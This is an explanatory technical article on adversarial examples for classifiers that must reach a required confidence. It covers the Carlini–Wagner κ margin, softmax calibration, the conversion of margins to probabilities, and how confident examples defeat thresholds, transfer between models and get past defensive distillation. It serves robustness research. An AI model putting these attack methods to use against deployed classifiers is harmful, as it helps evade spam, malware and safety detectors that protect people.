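# Adversarial attacks that must reach a stated confidence

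## What it means to fool a classifier with confidence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The classifier might sort photographs by what they show, filter spam, or detect malicious files. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. Wide interest came a decade later, after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see could make deep neural networks mislabel images.

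In the simplest version of the problem, an attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, however narrowly the wrong class wins. Many attacks must also meet a confidence requirement, a minimum confidence that the classifier must give the wrong class, such as 95 per cent. This requirement affects how much the attacker has to change the input and which defences can stop the attack.

### From scores to labels

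An image classifier takes an input x, a list of pixel intensities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Logits can be any number. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The classifier predicts the class with the largest of these numbers, and that number is its confidence.

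In an invented example, a classifier with only two classes, stop sign and speed-limit sign, gives a photograph of a stop sign the logits 5 and 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a lead of 4 gives 98.2 per cent confidence in "stop". A class's logit margin is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so the margin here is 4 for "stop" and −4 for "speed limit". The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which the two leading classes tie, so that the margin is zero. At a tie, each leading class has 50 per cent confidence if there are only two classes, but can have anywhere between 10 and 50 per cent if there are ten.

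An attacker also needs to measure the size of a change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual measures. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of a small greyscale image by 0.01, the L∞ distance is 0.01 and the L2 distance is 0.28. If the attacker instead shifts only one pixel, by 0.28, both distances are 0.28. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that neither norm is a perfect guide to what people notice.

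A targeted attack must make the classifier output one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack may produce any wrong class. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same. Biggio and Roli prefer the terms "error-specific" and "error-generic" because older security papers used "targeted" to refer to the choice of victim.

An attack depends on what the attacker knows as well as what the attacker wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its internal weights, and can compute how each pixel affects each logit. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals, but papers differ on what access remains. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) lets the attacker send inputs to the model and read the outputs. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) forbids even that, so its attacker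 trains a surrogate model on similar data and attacks the surrogate, hoping that the result also works on the real target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, also divides attacks on a finished model into white-box and black-box, and covers transferability under a separate heading.

### Three attackers and one stop sign

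Suppose the best available change to the photograph raises the margin of "speed limit" by 2 for every unit of L2 distance. Real networks are not this regular, but they can come close. For the first 1,000 test images of two standard datasets, Carlini and Wagner followed the straight path from each image to its adversarial version and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The softmax output along such a path follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and steep near the boundary.

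One attacker wants only to cross the boundary by the shortest route. Write δ for the change and m(x + δ) for the logit margin of the wrong class. The task is then to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) > 0.

In the example the boundary lies at a distance of 2. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack that stops there a zero-confidence attack, because its results sit on the decision boundary. The zero refers to the logit margin, since softmax confidence at that point is still 50 per cent. In practice programmers ask for a very small positive margin to ensure that the result lands on the wrong side. The attack gives the distance from the photograph to the nearest misclassified image. Researchers often report the median distance over many images, which *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) points out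 is the perturbation budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

Another attacker needs "speed limit" at 95 per cent confidence and wants to change the photograph as little as possible. Between two classes, 95 per cent corresponds to a margin of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, so the attacker must travel (4 + 2.94)/2 = 3.47 units. Only the constraint is new:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) ≥ κ.

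The symbol κ comes from Carlini and Wagner, whose attack lets the user choose the margin. A designer can learn from the result how much an input has to change before the model makes a mistake that a person or another program would act on.

A third attacker has a fixed perturbation budget ε and pushes the wrong class as high as the budget allows:

maximise m(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

With ε = 4 the classifier is 98.2 per cent confident in "speed limit", the same confidence it originally had in "stop". With ε = 3 it still misclassifies the sign, but its confidence is 88.1 per cent, which is too low if the attack must reach 95. This attack measures the worst outcome within a limit on the attacker, so it suits cases where the limit is known or where a designer wants to see how damage grows as the limit is raised.

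In the example, all three attackers move along the same line and stop at different places. In a real network they can move in different directions, because the direction of the nearest boundary point may differ from the direction in which the margin eventually becomes largest. Zhang and colleagues note that a bound on the size of the change is a simple convex constraint, unlike a bound on the margin, and they regard the fixed-budget problem as the easier of the two to compute.

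Names for these two kinds of attack vary between papers. Cinà and colleagues use MinNorm for attacks that look for the smallest change and FixedBudget for those that work within ε. Demontis and colleagues use "minimum-distance" and "maximum-confidence", and *Security Matters* (2018) uses "least-cost" and "bounded". Most confusingly, *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls projected gradient descent, the standard fixed-budget attack, "minimum-confidence", presumably referring to confidence in the correct class. Anyone comparing results across papers therefore has to check what each attack optimised.

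Researchers also disagree about which goal deserves attention. Zhang and colleagues call the zero-confidence attack the more realistic setting. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They explain that early researchers looked for tiny changes to study how unstable deep networks were, whereas an attacker who can make a larger change has no reason to stop at the boundary. Serban and colleagues add that in most deployments nobody looks at the inputs, and a machine does not distinguish a small change from a large one. Biggio and Roli's position seems stronger for questions of security, though minimum distance remains the right tool for measuring sensitivity, as they grant.

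They overreach, though, in claiming that minimally perturbed examples support guarantees only against an average level of perturbation. An evaluator can sort the minimum distances and plot the share that fall within each ε, as *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) recommends, and the resulting curve gives the error rate at every budget. The curve doesn't show how confident those errors could become within the same budget.

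Early taxonomies also include the goal of "confidence reduction", which *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) lists first among four aims, before any form of misclassification. In the stop-sign example, an attacker with a budget of only 1.5 cannot reach the boundary but can lower the confidence in "stop" from 98.2 to 73.1 per cent. Serban and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the literature on adversarial examples had not explored this aim. It matters for any system that ignores its predictions below some level of confidence, because the attacker can then block a correct answer without producing a wrong one.

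### Why the nearest point is often not enough

An adversarial example on the decision boundary can fail if the boundary moves slightly. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) made this point about spam filters and detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which first appeared in 2013. They wrote that an attacker strictly needs only to cross the boundary, but that attacks that barely cross it are "easily thwarted by slightly adjusting the decision threshold". They therefore had their attacker minimise the detector's score within a maximum distance from the original file.

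Suppose the operator of the sign classifier acts only on predictions with a confidence of at least τ = 0.9. The zero-confidence example, at 50 per cent, and the one at 88.1 per cent both fail, while the example built for 95 per cent passes. According to *New CleverHans Feature*, an attacker who knows τ should therefore prefer the more confident of two candidates and use the remaining computation on inputs that have not yet reached the threshold.

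Small disturbances can also undo a boundary example. Digital images store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, but attacks usually search over continuous values and round at the end. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely mattered for cruder attacks that change pixels by 10 per cent. Their own attacks made much smaller changes, which rounding could undo, so they counted successes only after rounding and repaired spoiled examples by searching over single-pixel changes. The attacker cannot make such repairs after camera noise or a second round of compression. Suppose a disturbance lowers the margin of "speed limit" by 0.1. The zero-confidence example reverts to "stop", while the example with a margin of 2.94 drops to 2.84 and is still classified as "speed limit", at about 94.5 per cent.

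Confidence matters more when an attack must transfer from a surrogate model to a target, because the two models' decision boundaries differ. A point that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may still lie on the correct side of the target's. Demontis and colleagues used maximum-confidence attacks in their experiments for this reason, and described it as widely acknowledged that higher confidence makes transfer more likely but requires larger changes to the input.

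The remaining reason is that examples sitting on the boundary can mislead the people who build defences. A defence that shifts the boundary a little, or smooths away faint noise, will catch these examples, and its designers may conclude that it works. Biggio and Roli report that high-confidence examples later defeated several defences proposed against minimally perturbed ones. In their own work with iCub, a humanoid robot whose vision system had to recognise 28 kinds of object, one version of the classifier rejected images whose internal features lay far from those of the training images. This helped only against small perturbations. Larger ones made the features of the altered images indistinguishable from those of the target class, although an altered picture of, say, laundry detergent still looked nothing like a cup. *DNNShield* (2022) makes a similar case with two adversarial versions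 of one picture. The version classified with more confidence had more distortion, though still invisible to the eye, and it defeated existing defences.

### Confidence is not the chance of being right

Softmax confidence is a score whose size depends partly on the scale of the logits, so a confidence of 98 per cent need not mean a 98 per cent chance that the label is correct. Halving both logits in the stop-sign example lowers the confidence from 98.2 to 88.1 per cent without changing the predicted label or the decision boundary. Reaching the same stated confidence can therefore be much harder on one model than on another that makes identical decisions.

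Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence scores and its accuracy. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) defines a model as well calibrated when predictions made with probability p are correct about p of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes calculating it by grouping predictions with similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps.

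Simple networks of the early 2000s were usually well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) notes that Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the best networks of that time were not, and attributes this to training that rewards high scores for the correct class without regard to finer differences in probability. Poorly calibrated networks have usually been overconfident, and the 2026 survey of foundation models still describes the error this way. However, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that newer image classifiers tend to be underconfident on images like those they were trained on. It also found that higher accuracy did not bring better calibration. ConvNeXt reached 86.2 per cent accuracy with a calibration error of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer reached 81.8 per cent with an error of 0.038. Because the direction of the error depends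 on the model, a softmax score can't be taken as the probability of being right without checking the model's calibration.

Even a perfect result on this test would offer little protection, because calibration is an average over ordinary inputs and an attacker does not pick inputs at random. Biggio and colleagues observed that a classifier's score is poorly constrained where training data are scarce, and that an attack that keeps lowering the score can easily end up in such a region. Papernot and colleagues cite an example from Nguyen and colleagues, in which a network labelled an image of noise as a television with high confidence. A classifier could be right about 98 of every 100 ordinary photographs to which it gives 98 per cent confidence and still be wrong about every photograph that an attacker has prepared to reach that confidence.

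## How a confidence requirement is written into an attack

Finding the smallest change that gives a chosen wrong class t a margin of at least κ is hard for optimisation software, because a network's margin is a highly non-linear function of the pixels. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, published in 2016, turns this into a problem that gradient descent can handle. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) names a newer suite, AutoAttack, as the standard test of robustness, partly because it has no parameters to tune. But specifying how confident the errors should be requires a parameter, and researchers still use κ for this.

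### The attack step by step

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and Z_i for the logit of class i. Instead of treating the margin as a constraint, the attack adds a penalty to the distance and minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′).

The first term is the squared L2 distance. The second is a positive constant c times a loss that falls as the target class gains on its rivals:

f(x′) = max( max{Z_i(x′) : i ≠ t} − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

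The difference inside the brackets is −m, the negative of the target's logit margin. So f equals −m while m is below κ, and −κ once m reaches κ. The constant c sets how much extra squared distance is worth accepting for one more unit of margin. Szegedy and colleagues had already combined a distance and a loss this way, but with a different loss.

The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. One method is to clip, after each step, any pixel that has left the range. Carlini and Wagner point out that this can work poorly with optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps, because clipping moves the point from which the next step starts. Clipping inside the formula avoids that problem but creates flat regions. Once the unclipped value of a pixel is well above 1, small changes to it don't affect the result, so the gradient is zero and cannot guide the optimiser to bring the value back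 down.

Their own solution gives each pixel a new variable w_i and sets

x′_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1).

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x′_i lies between 0 and 1 whatever value w_i takes, and the optimiser can search over w without constraint. For example, a w_i of 0 gives a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, and a w_i of 2 gives 0.982. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions but took much longer.

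The attacker must also choose c. If c is too small, leaving the image almost unchanged minimizes the objective. If it is too large, the first steps follow whichever direction raises the margin fastest, regardless of distance, and the final change is larger than necessary. On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, attacks with κ = 0 rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. They always succeeded when c was above 1, but the changes to the images were larger.

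Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search for the smallest c that works. In 70 per cent of cases this gave a distance within 5 per cent of the one found with the best c, and in 98 per cent within 30 per cent. To compare versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps of Adam each, or 200,000 steps per image. They considered this practical for an attacker because no attack took more than a few minutes. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the number of iterations as impractical for training a network on adversarial examples to make it more robust.

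### What κ changes

While the margin is below κ, the loss term pushes the image in the direction that raises the margin. Once the margin passes κ, f is constant and its gradient is zero, so only the distance term has an effect, and it pulls the image back towards the original. If the margin drops below κ again, the loss term resumes pushing. With a large enough c, the image settles where the margin is exactly κ. Without the floor at −κ, a large c would make the attack keep raising the margin past κ, which would require a larger change to the image.

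In the stop-sign example, the margin of "speed limit" starts at −4 and rises by 2 for every unit of distance d. Until the margin reaches κ, the attack minimises d² − c(2d − 4), which is smallest at d = c. A κ of 2.94, equivalent to 95 per cent confidence when there are two classes, requires a distance of 3.47. With c = 1, the attack stops at a distance of 1, and the classifier still predicts "stop". With c = 2.5, the attack reaches a margin of 1, and the classifier predicts "speed limit" with only 73.1 per cent confidence. Any c of 3.47 or more gives a distance of 3.47, because moving further would no longer reduce the loss.

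The case of c = 2.5 affects how the binary search should test for success. Carlini and Wagner describe choosing the smallest c for which f(x′) ≤ 0, which is the right test for κ = 0, the setting in their main experiments. When κ is positive, f still falls to zero at the decision boundary, so the same test would accept c = 2 and return an image with no margin. A search for confident examples has to check that f has reached −κ.

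Default settings can also remove the requirement. *l2 attack*, an implementation of the method on GitHub, sets the confidence parameter to 0 unless the user changes it. According to a comment in the code, higher values produce examples that are "farther away, but more strongly classified as adversarial".

### Why the requirement is on logits

The requirement could instead be written in terms of the softmax probability, which is the number people call confidence. Carlini and Wagner tested this choice by running their attack on MNIST with seven loss functions, all without an extra margin. The table gives their results with the tanh change of variables. The average case is for a randomly chosen wrong class, and the worst case is for the wrong class that was hardest to reach after they tried them all.

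| Loss function | Success, average case | Success, worst case | Mean L2 distance, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 4.35 |
| Highest rival probability minus target probability | 44% | 18% | 3.22 |
| The same, smoothed | 44% | 17% | 3.47 |
| 0.5 minus target probability | 55% | 24% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of target probability | 100% | 100% | 3.58 |
| Highest rival logit minus target logit | 100% | 100% | 3.47 |
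| The same, smoothed | 100% | 100% | 3.53 |

The distances cover only successful attacks. The 3.22 in the second row leaves out the 56 per cent of cases in which the attack failed, which were probably the harder ones, so it doesn't show that the attack is better. In Carlini and Wagner's figures, cross-entropy, the usual training loss, always succeeded but needed larger changes, while the three losses based on plain probabilities often failed. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless call cross-entropy the worst performer.

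The fourth row requests a given confidence most directly, with a loss that stays positive until the target's probability reaches 0.5. Carlini and Wagner attribute its failures to the shape of softmax. On the way to an adversarial example, the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the original image. The attack moves away from the original only if c is larger than the inverse of the slope there. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. The attack therefore needed a c of about a million to start moving, which was also the average value that their search chose for this loss. Because c stays the same while the gradient grows enormously, a c large enough to start the attack is too large a few steps later, and the attack then follows the steepest direction regardless of distance.

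The paper applies a similar argument to cross-entropy, but this is less convincing. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, and taking the logarithm largely cancels the probability's flatness at the start of the attack. At the original stop-sign photograph, where "speed limit" has a probability of 1.8 per cent, the probability changes at a rate of 0.018 per unit of margin, but its logarithm changes at a rate of 0.98. The paper's formula for the fifth row, −log(2F_t − 2), where F_t is the target's probability, must be a misprint, because it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If the intended formula was −log(2F_t), it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, and the paper does not explain why the two gave different distances.

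Taking the logarithm of the probability does not help when confidence is already high, which is where a confidence requirement matters most. At 99 per cent confidence, the probability and its logarithm both rise at a rate of only about 0.01 per unit of margin, and at 99.9 per cent the rate is 0.001. The margin itself still changes at a rate of 1. In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) give this as a reason for working with logits, because the gradient of the softmax output fades soon after the image leaves the boundary, and an attacker following it loses the direction that leads further away.

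With two classes, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1 once the logit margin exceeds about 17. Carlini and Wagner used margins of up to 40 when they tested whether confident adversarial examples also fool other models. A requirement stated as a 32-bit probability could not have distinguished a margin of 20 from one of 40.

### From a margin to a confidence

A deployed system usually compares a probability with a threshold, so an attacker who works with margins has to convert one into the other. For a target class t among K classes, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(Z_t) gives

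p = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠t} e^(Z_i − Z_t)).

The sum has K − 1 terms, one for each rival class. The strongest rival trails the target by exactly m, so its term is e^(−m). Every other term is positive and no larger than that. The sum therefore lies between e^(−m) and (K − 1)e^(−m), which gives

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) ≤ p ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The confidence is lowest when all the competing classes have equal scores. It approaches its upper limit when one of them scores far above the rest, so that only two classes effectively matter. The upper limit doesn't depend on the number of classes, K, but the lower limit falls as K grows.

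| Margin m | Lowest confidence, 10 classes | Lowest confidence, 1,000 classes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2.94 | 67.9% | 1.9% | 95% |
| 5 | 94.3% | 12.9% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 95.7% | 99.995% |

A margin of 5 is a demanding requirement on MNIST, which has ten classes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the same margin could in principle leave the target class with a confidence of 12.9 per cent. This would require all 999 other classes to have the same logit, which is unlikely in practice, but a photograph of a dog can easily have dozens of plausible breeds with logits close to the highest.

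To guarantee a confidence of τ whatever the rivals do, the attacker needs

m ≥ log( (K − 1) · τ/(1 − τ) ).

To guarantee 99 per cent confidence, the logit margin must be at least 6.79 with 10 classes and 11.50 with 1,000. A margin below 4.60 cannot give 99 per cent with any number of classes. Between 4.60 and the guaranteed value, whether the confidence reaches 99 per cent depends on how the remaining logits are spread.

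An attacker who sets κ to the guaranteed value will usually change the image more than necessary. The exact condition avoids this. A probability of at least τ means that the sum over the rivals is at most (1 − τ)/τ, and taking logarithms gives

Z_t − log Σ_{i≠t} e^(Z_i) ≥ log( τ/(1 − τ) ).

The left side is the log-odds of the target class. It resembles the margin, except that the logarithm of the sum replaces the highest rival logit. The logarithm exceeds that logit by at most log(K − 1), and the difference reaches this maximum when all the rival logits are equal.

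Suppose a ten-class network gives the target a logit of 5 and every other class a logit of 0. The margin is 5, but the left side is only 2.80, short of the 4.60 needed for 99 per cent confidence. If eight of the nine rivals drop to −10, the margin is still 5, but the left side rises to almost 5 and the confidence passes 99 per cent. Lowering those eight logits does not improve a loss based only on the margin. The exact expression can replace the margin in the loss, with log(τ/(1 − τ)) replacing κ. Its gradient pushes down all the rवals' logits, the largest ones most, and does not fade as the target's probability approaches 1. This loss is the better choice when the attacker knows the system's threshold, while a plain margin is enough when the aim is only to move well past the decision boundary.

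### When the attack falls short of the requirement

A penalty pushes the optimiser towards κ but does not guarantee that it gets there. If the search over c is too coarse, or the optimiser runs out of steps, the attack can return an image that crosses the boundary by less than the requested margin. Li and colleagues ran a standard implementation of the Carlini and Wagner attack and found that the images did not always reach κ, depending on the number of iterations and other settings.

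They wanted to fool networks that detect whether someone has manipulated a photograph, and they needed reliable control over the strength of each attack. Their first idea was to keep attacking until the image quality had dropped to a set level. Preliminary experiments showed that more distortion did not necessarily produce a stronger attack, because the decision boundary is so intricate. They then changed the stopping rule instead. The attack continues until the margin exceeds a required value, and if it never does, they count the attack as a failure and return no image. (They write this value as c, which has nothing to do with Carlini and Wagner's constant, and they call the margin itself "confidence".)

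This rule works with any attack that proceeds in steps. Li and colleagues added it to four, including the Carlini and Wagner attack and the iterative fast gradient sign method, which repeatedly shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. On one network, the sign method needed only one or two steps when the required margin was zero, and more as the margin rose. Nearly all the attacks met the requirement on the network they were made on. An image that fell short could not count as a success, whereas with a plain penalty, a reported success rate of 100 per cent may mean only that every image was misclassified.

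A requirement can also be impossible to meet. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a network that scores how clearly an object is visible in a CT scan, from 0 to 1. They converted this single score into four artificial logits. Their attacks were untargeted, so the loss compared the correct class with the highest-scoring other class. The success rate hardly changed up to a κ of about 0.5 and then dropped sharply. They say it hardly changed at first because the optimiser's solutions already had more margin than a small κ required, and then dropped because the optimiser could not separate the artificial logits any further. An exact solution of Carlini and Wagner's problem would have no surplus margin, so the initial plateau probably arose either because the optimiser overshot or because dividing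 a continuous score into four classes created jumps. Balli and colleagues used κ = 0.01 for their remaining tests.

Some researchers want an attack that can fall short. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, built one for particle physics, where the question is whether ordinary measurement error could have changed how a network classified an event. They minimise

η + β(p − g)²,

where η is the average squared change to the input, with each change measured relative to the experimental uncertainty of that value, p is the softmax score of the original class, g is the score they want it to have, usually 0, and β is normally 1. Because p lies between 0 and 1, leaving the input alone costs at most 1, so a change with η above 1 is never worth making. If the label can be changed only by implausibly large errors, the attack leaves it as it was.

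In a test on a handwritten 9, the attack reduced the score for "9" to 6 per cent, and the network classified the digit as a 4 with 93 per cent confidence, although the attack had set no target for "4". One weakness of the design is that softmax is flat when the network is extremely confident in the original class, so the penalty barely changes near the original input. An unchanged label could then mean either that the classification is robust or that the gradient was too small to follow.

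A constraint can also cover more than confidence. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, studied Gaussian process classifiers, statistical models that give a measure of uncertainty along with each prediction. They found that rejecting inputs with high uncertainty stopped adversarial examples in many settings, even without tuning the threshold. An attacker who knows about such a check has to satisfy it as well, and Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, wrote that attack as

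minimise ‖δ‖ subject to confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x).

The second condition requires the model to be no more uncertain about the altered input than about the original. The tests covered spam filtering and pairs of classes from two image datasets, with models trained on only 750 examples. Adding the condition increased the average change to the input very little, from 0.006 to 0.008 on spam and from 0.029 to 0.030 for telling a 3 from an 8. The average stayed at 0.053 for telling a 1 from a 9.

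Grosse and colleagues report success on every input, but add that many examples ended at about 0.948 rather than the required 0.95. Under Li and colleagues' rule these would be failures, and a system with a cut-off at 0.95 would reject them all. The attacker could avoid this by giving the solver a requirement slightly above the system's cut-off.

### Why the same κ means different things on different models

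Rescaling a network's logits changes its margins but not its decisions, so the same κ can be hard to meet on one network and trivial on another. The difference can be large for networks trained with defensive distillation, which Papernot and others proposed as protection against adversarial examples.

The method divides the logits by a number called the temperature, T, before softmax. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender first trains a network at a high temperature, then runs it on the training images and records its probabilities as "soft labels", such as 80 per cent seven and 20 per cent one for a digit. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape on these labels, again at the high temperature. The soft labels were meant to keep this network from fitting the training data too closely, and so remove the weak spots that attackers exploit.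 Finally, the defender sets the temperature back to 1 and uses the second network. According to *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), the purpose of this last step is to raise the confidence of the predictions.

Training pushes the probability of the correct class close to its label. Because the logits are divided by the temperature T before softmax, the network learns logits about T times larger, and they stay that large when the division is removed. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482, or 83 times as large, for one distilled at a temperature of 100.

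With logits of that size, softmax gives the leading class almost all of the probability. The other probabilities are often so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds both them and the gradient to zero. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) calls this gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient can't find them.

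Attacks that use logits can also fail, for a different reason. An earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues chose which pixels to change by adding up the effects on all the logits. It gave equal weight to a drop in the leading class's logit from 10 to 0 and a rise in a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90, even though the rise has no effect on the prediction. Carlini and Wagner (2016) report in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that larger logits made this flaw worse, and that distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the attack's success rate to 0.45 per cent.

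Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by the temperature T again before computing softmax, following the gradient of the result, and making two smaller changes to how the attack selected pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4 per cent of images against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86 per cent and changed 45 pixels on average, so the distilled network was no safer. In their longer paper, they found that their L2 attack succeeded on every image without dividing the logits by T, and that the temperature had almost no correlation with the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they wrote that they did not know why.

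In the stop-sign example, multiplying both logits by 100 makes the margin of "speed limit" start at −400 and rise by 200 for every unit of distance. The boundary is still at a distance of 2, but a κ of 2.94 now requires a distance of only 2.01 instead of 3.47, so an example can meet the requirement while sitting almost on the boundary. To reach the old distance of 3.47, the attacker would have to set κ to 294. Stating the requirement as 95 per cent confidence does not avoid this problem, because the rescaled network also reaches 95 per cent at 2.01.

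Undistilled networks also differ in how much distortion a given margin causes. When Li and colleagues attacked two detectors of the same kind of image manipulation, a margin of 13 on one caused about as much distortion as a margin of 80 on the other, so they chose a separate range of margins for each network.

Overlooking the scale can also distort comparisons between attacks. Grosse and colleagues tested their adversarial examples on Bayesian neural networks, which also report uncertainty. They used the Carlini and Wagner attack as a baseline, with κ = 0.7 to make its examples more confident. All their tasks had two classes, so a margin of 0.7 meant only 66.8 per cent confidence, while their own attack required 95 per cent. They found that their examples were often misclassified with high confidence and low uncertainty while the baseline's were not, and concluded that the two kinds of example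 differ. Part of that difference may come from the baseline's weaker confidence requirement.

κ becomes more comparable between networks when it is divided by the margin that each network typically gives the correct class on unaltered images. In the stop-sign example, that margin is 4 on the original network and 400 on the rescaled one. A κ of 2.94 on the first and 294 on the second therefore both become 0.735, and both correspond to the same change in the photograph. The correction is exact only when two networks differ by a constant factor. Networks with different architectures or training data also differ in how quickly the margin rises as the image is altered, and an evaluator can learn this only by measuring the distances between the original and altered images.

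## What the requirement costs in perturbation and success

To meet a confidence requirement, an attacker must change the input more or, if the perturbation budget is fixed, accept a lower success rate. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the exact size of both effects, and it explains much of what researchers have measured on deep networks.

### The cost in a linear classifier

In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Let m₀ be the lead of the correct class over the target class on the unaltered image, and let w be the target's weights minus those of the correct class. With two classes, a change δ gives the target a margin of

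w·δ − m₀,

where w·δ is the sum of each pixel's change times its weight. To reach a margin of κ, the attacker needs w·δ to be at least m₀ + κ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is never more than ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it equals that product when δ points in the same direction as w. The smallest L2 change that reaches κ is therefore

‖δ‖₂ = (m₀ + κ) / ‖w‖₂.

Crossing the boundary costs m₀/‖w‖₂, so the confidence requirement multiplies the cost by 1 + κ/m₀.

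Suppose that m₀ is 2, which means 88.1 per cent confidence in the correct class, and that ‖w‖₂ is 4.

| Required confidence | κ | Smallest L2 change | Multiple of the boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.24 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.65 | 3.3 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.23 | 4.5 |

At high confidence levels, each additional nine (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) requires about 0.58 more units of perturbation, so the required perturbation doesn't jump at any level below 100%.

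The extra distance, κ/‖w‖₂, is the same for every image, and for 99 per cent confidence it is 1.15 here. But the ratio of the total distance to the distance to the boundary varies a great deal. An image with m₀ = 0.5 is only 0.125 from the boundary, and reaching 99 per cent confidence takes ten times that distance. With m₀ = 8, the boundary is 2 units away, and the same confidence takes only 1.6 times that distance. The average ratio over a test set therefore depends heavily on how many of its images the classifier only just got right.

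For other norms, the attacker divides by the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w·δ that a change of size 1 can produce. The dual of the L2 norm is the L2 norm itself. The dual of the L∞ norm is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, because the best change shifts every pixel by the full amount in whichever direction helps. The cost becomes

‖δ‖∞ = (m₀ + κ) / ‖w‖₁.

If the image has 784 pixels with weights of equal magnitude, ‖w‖₂ = 4 means that each weight has magnitude 1/7 and ‖w‖₁ = 112. Crossing the boundary then takes a shift of 0.018 per pixel, or 4.6 of the 255 brightness steps. Reaching 99 per cent confidence takes 0.059, or 15 steps, which is still 3.3 times as much.

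If all the weight is on a single pixel instead, ‖w‖₁ is only 4 and the required shift is 1.65, which is impossible because pixel values range from 0 to 1. Even if the pixel starts at 0, raising it to 1 gives the target a margin of 2, or 88.1 per cent confidence, so the attacker can fool this classifier but cannot make it 99 per cent confident in the wrong class.

### Where deep networks depart from the formula

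In a deep network, the slope of the margin changes from one image to the next, so the gradient at the original image approximates w only near that image. Zhang and colleagues warn that attacks that treat the network as linear can end up far from the best solution. Their own attack uses the linear formula to take a step aimed at the required margin, then moves back towards the original image while keeping the margin roughly constant, and repeats both moves. It also corrects for pixels that have reached 0 or 1. Those pixels can contribute nothing further, so the others have to change more.

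The number of classes also affects how much perturbation is needed. When an attack raises the score for "cat" above the score for "spaniel", "terrier" may become the strongest rival, and the attacker then has to beat both. In a linear classifier with many classes, each further unit of margin therefore takes at least as much perturbation as the last. In a deep network it can take less, because the margin may rise more steeply beyond the boundary than before it.

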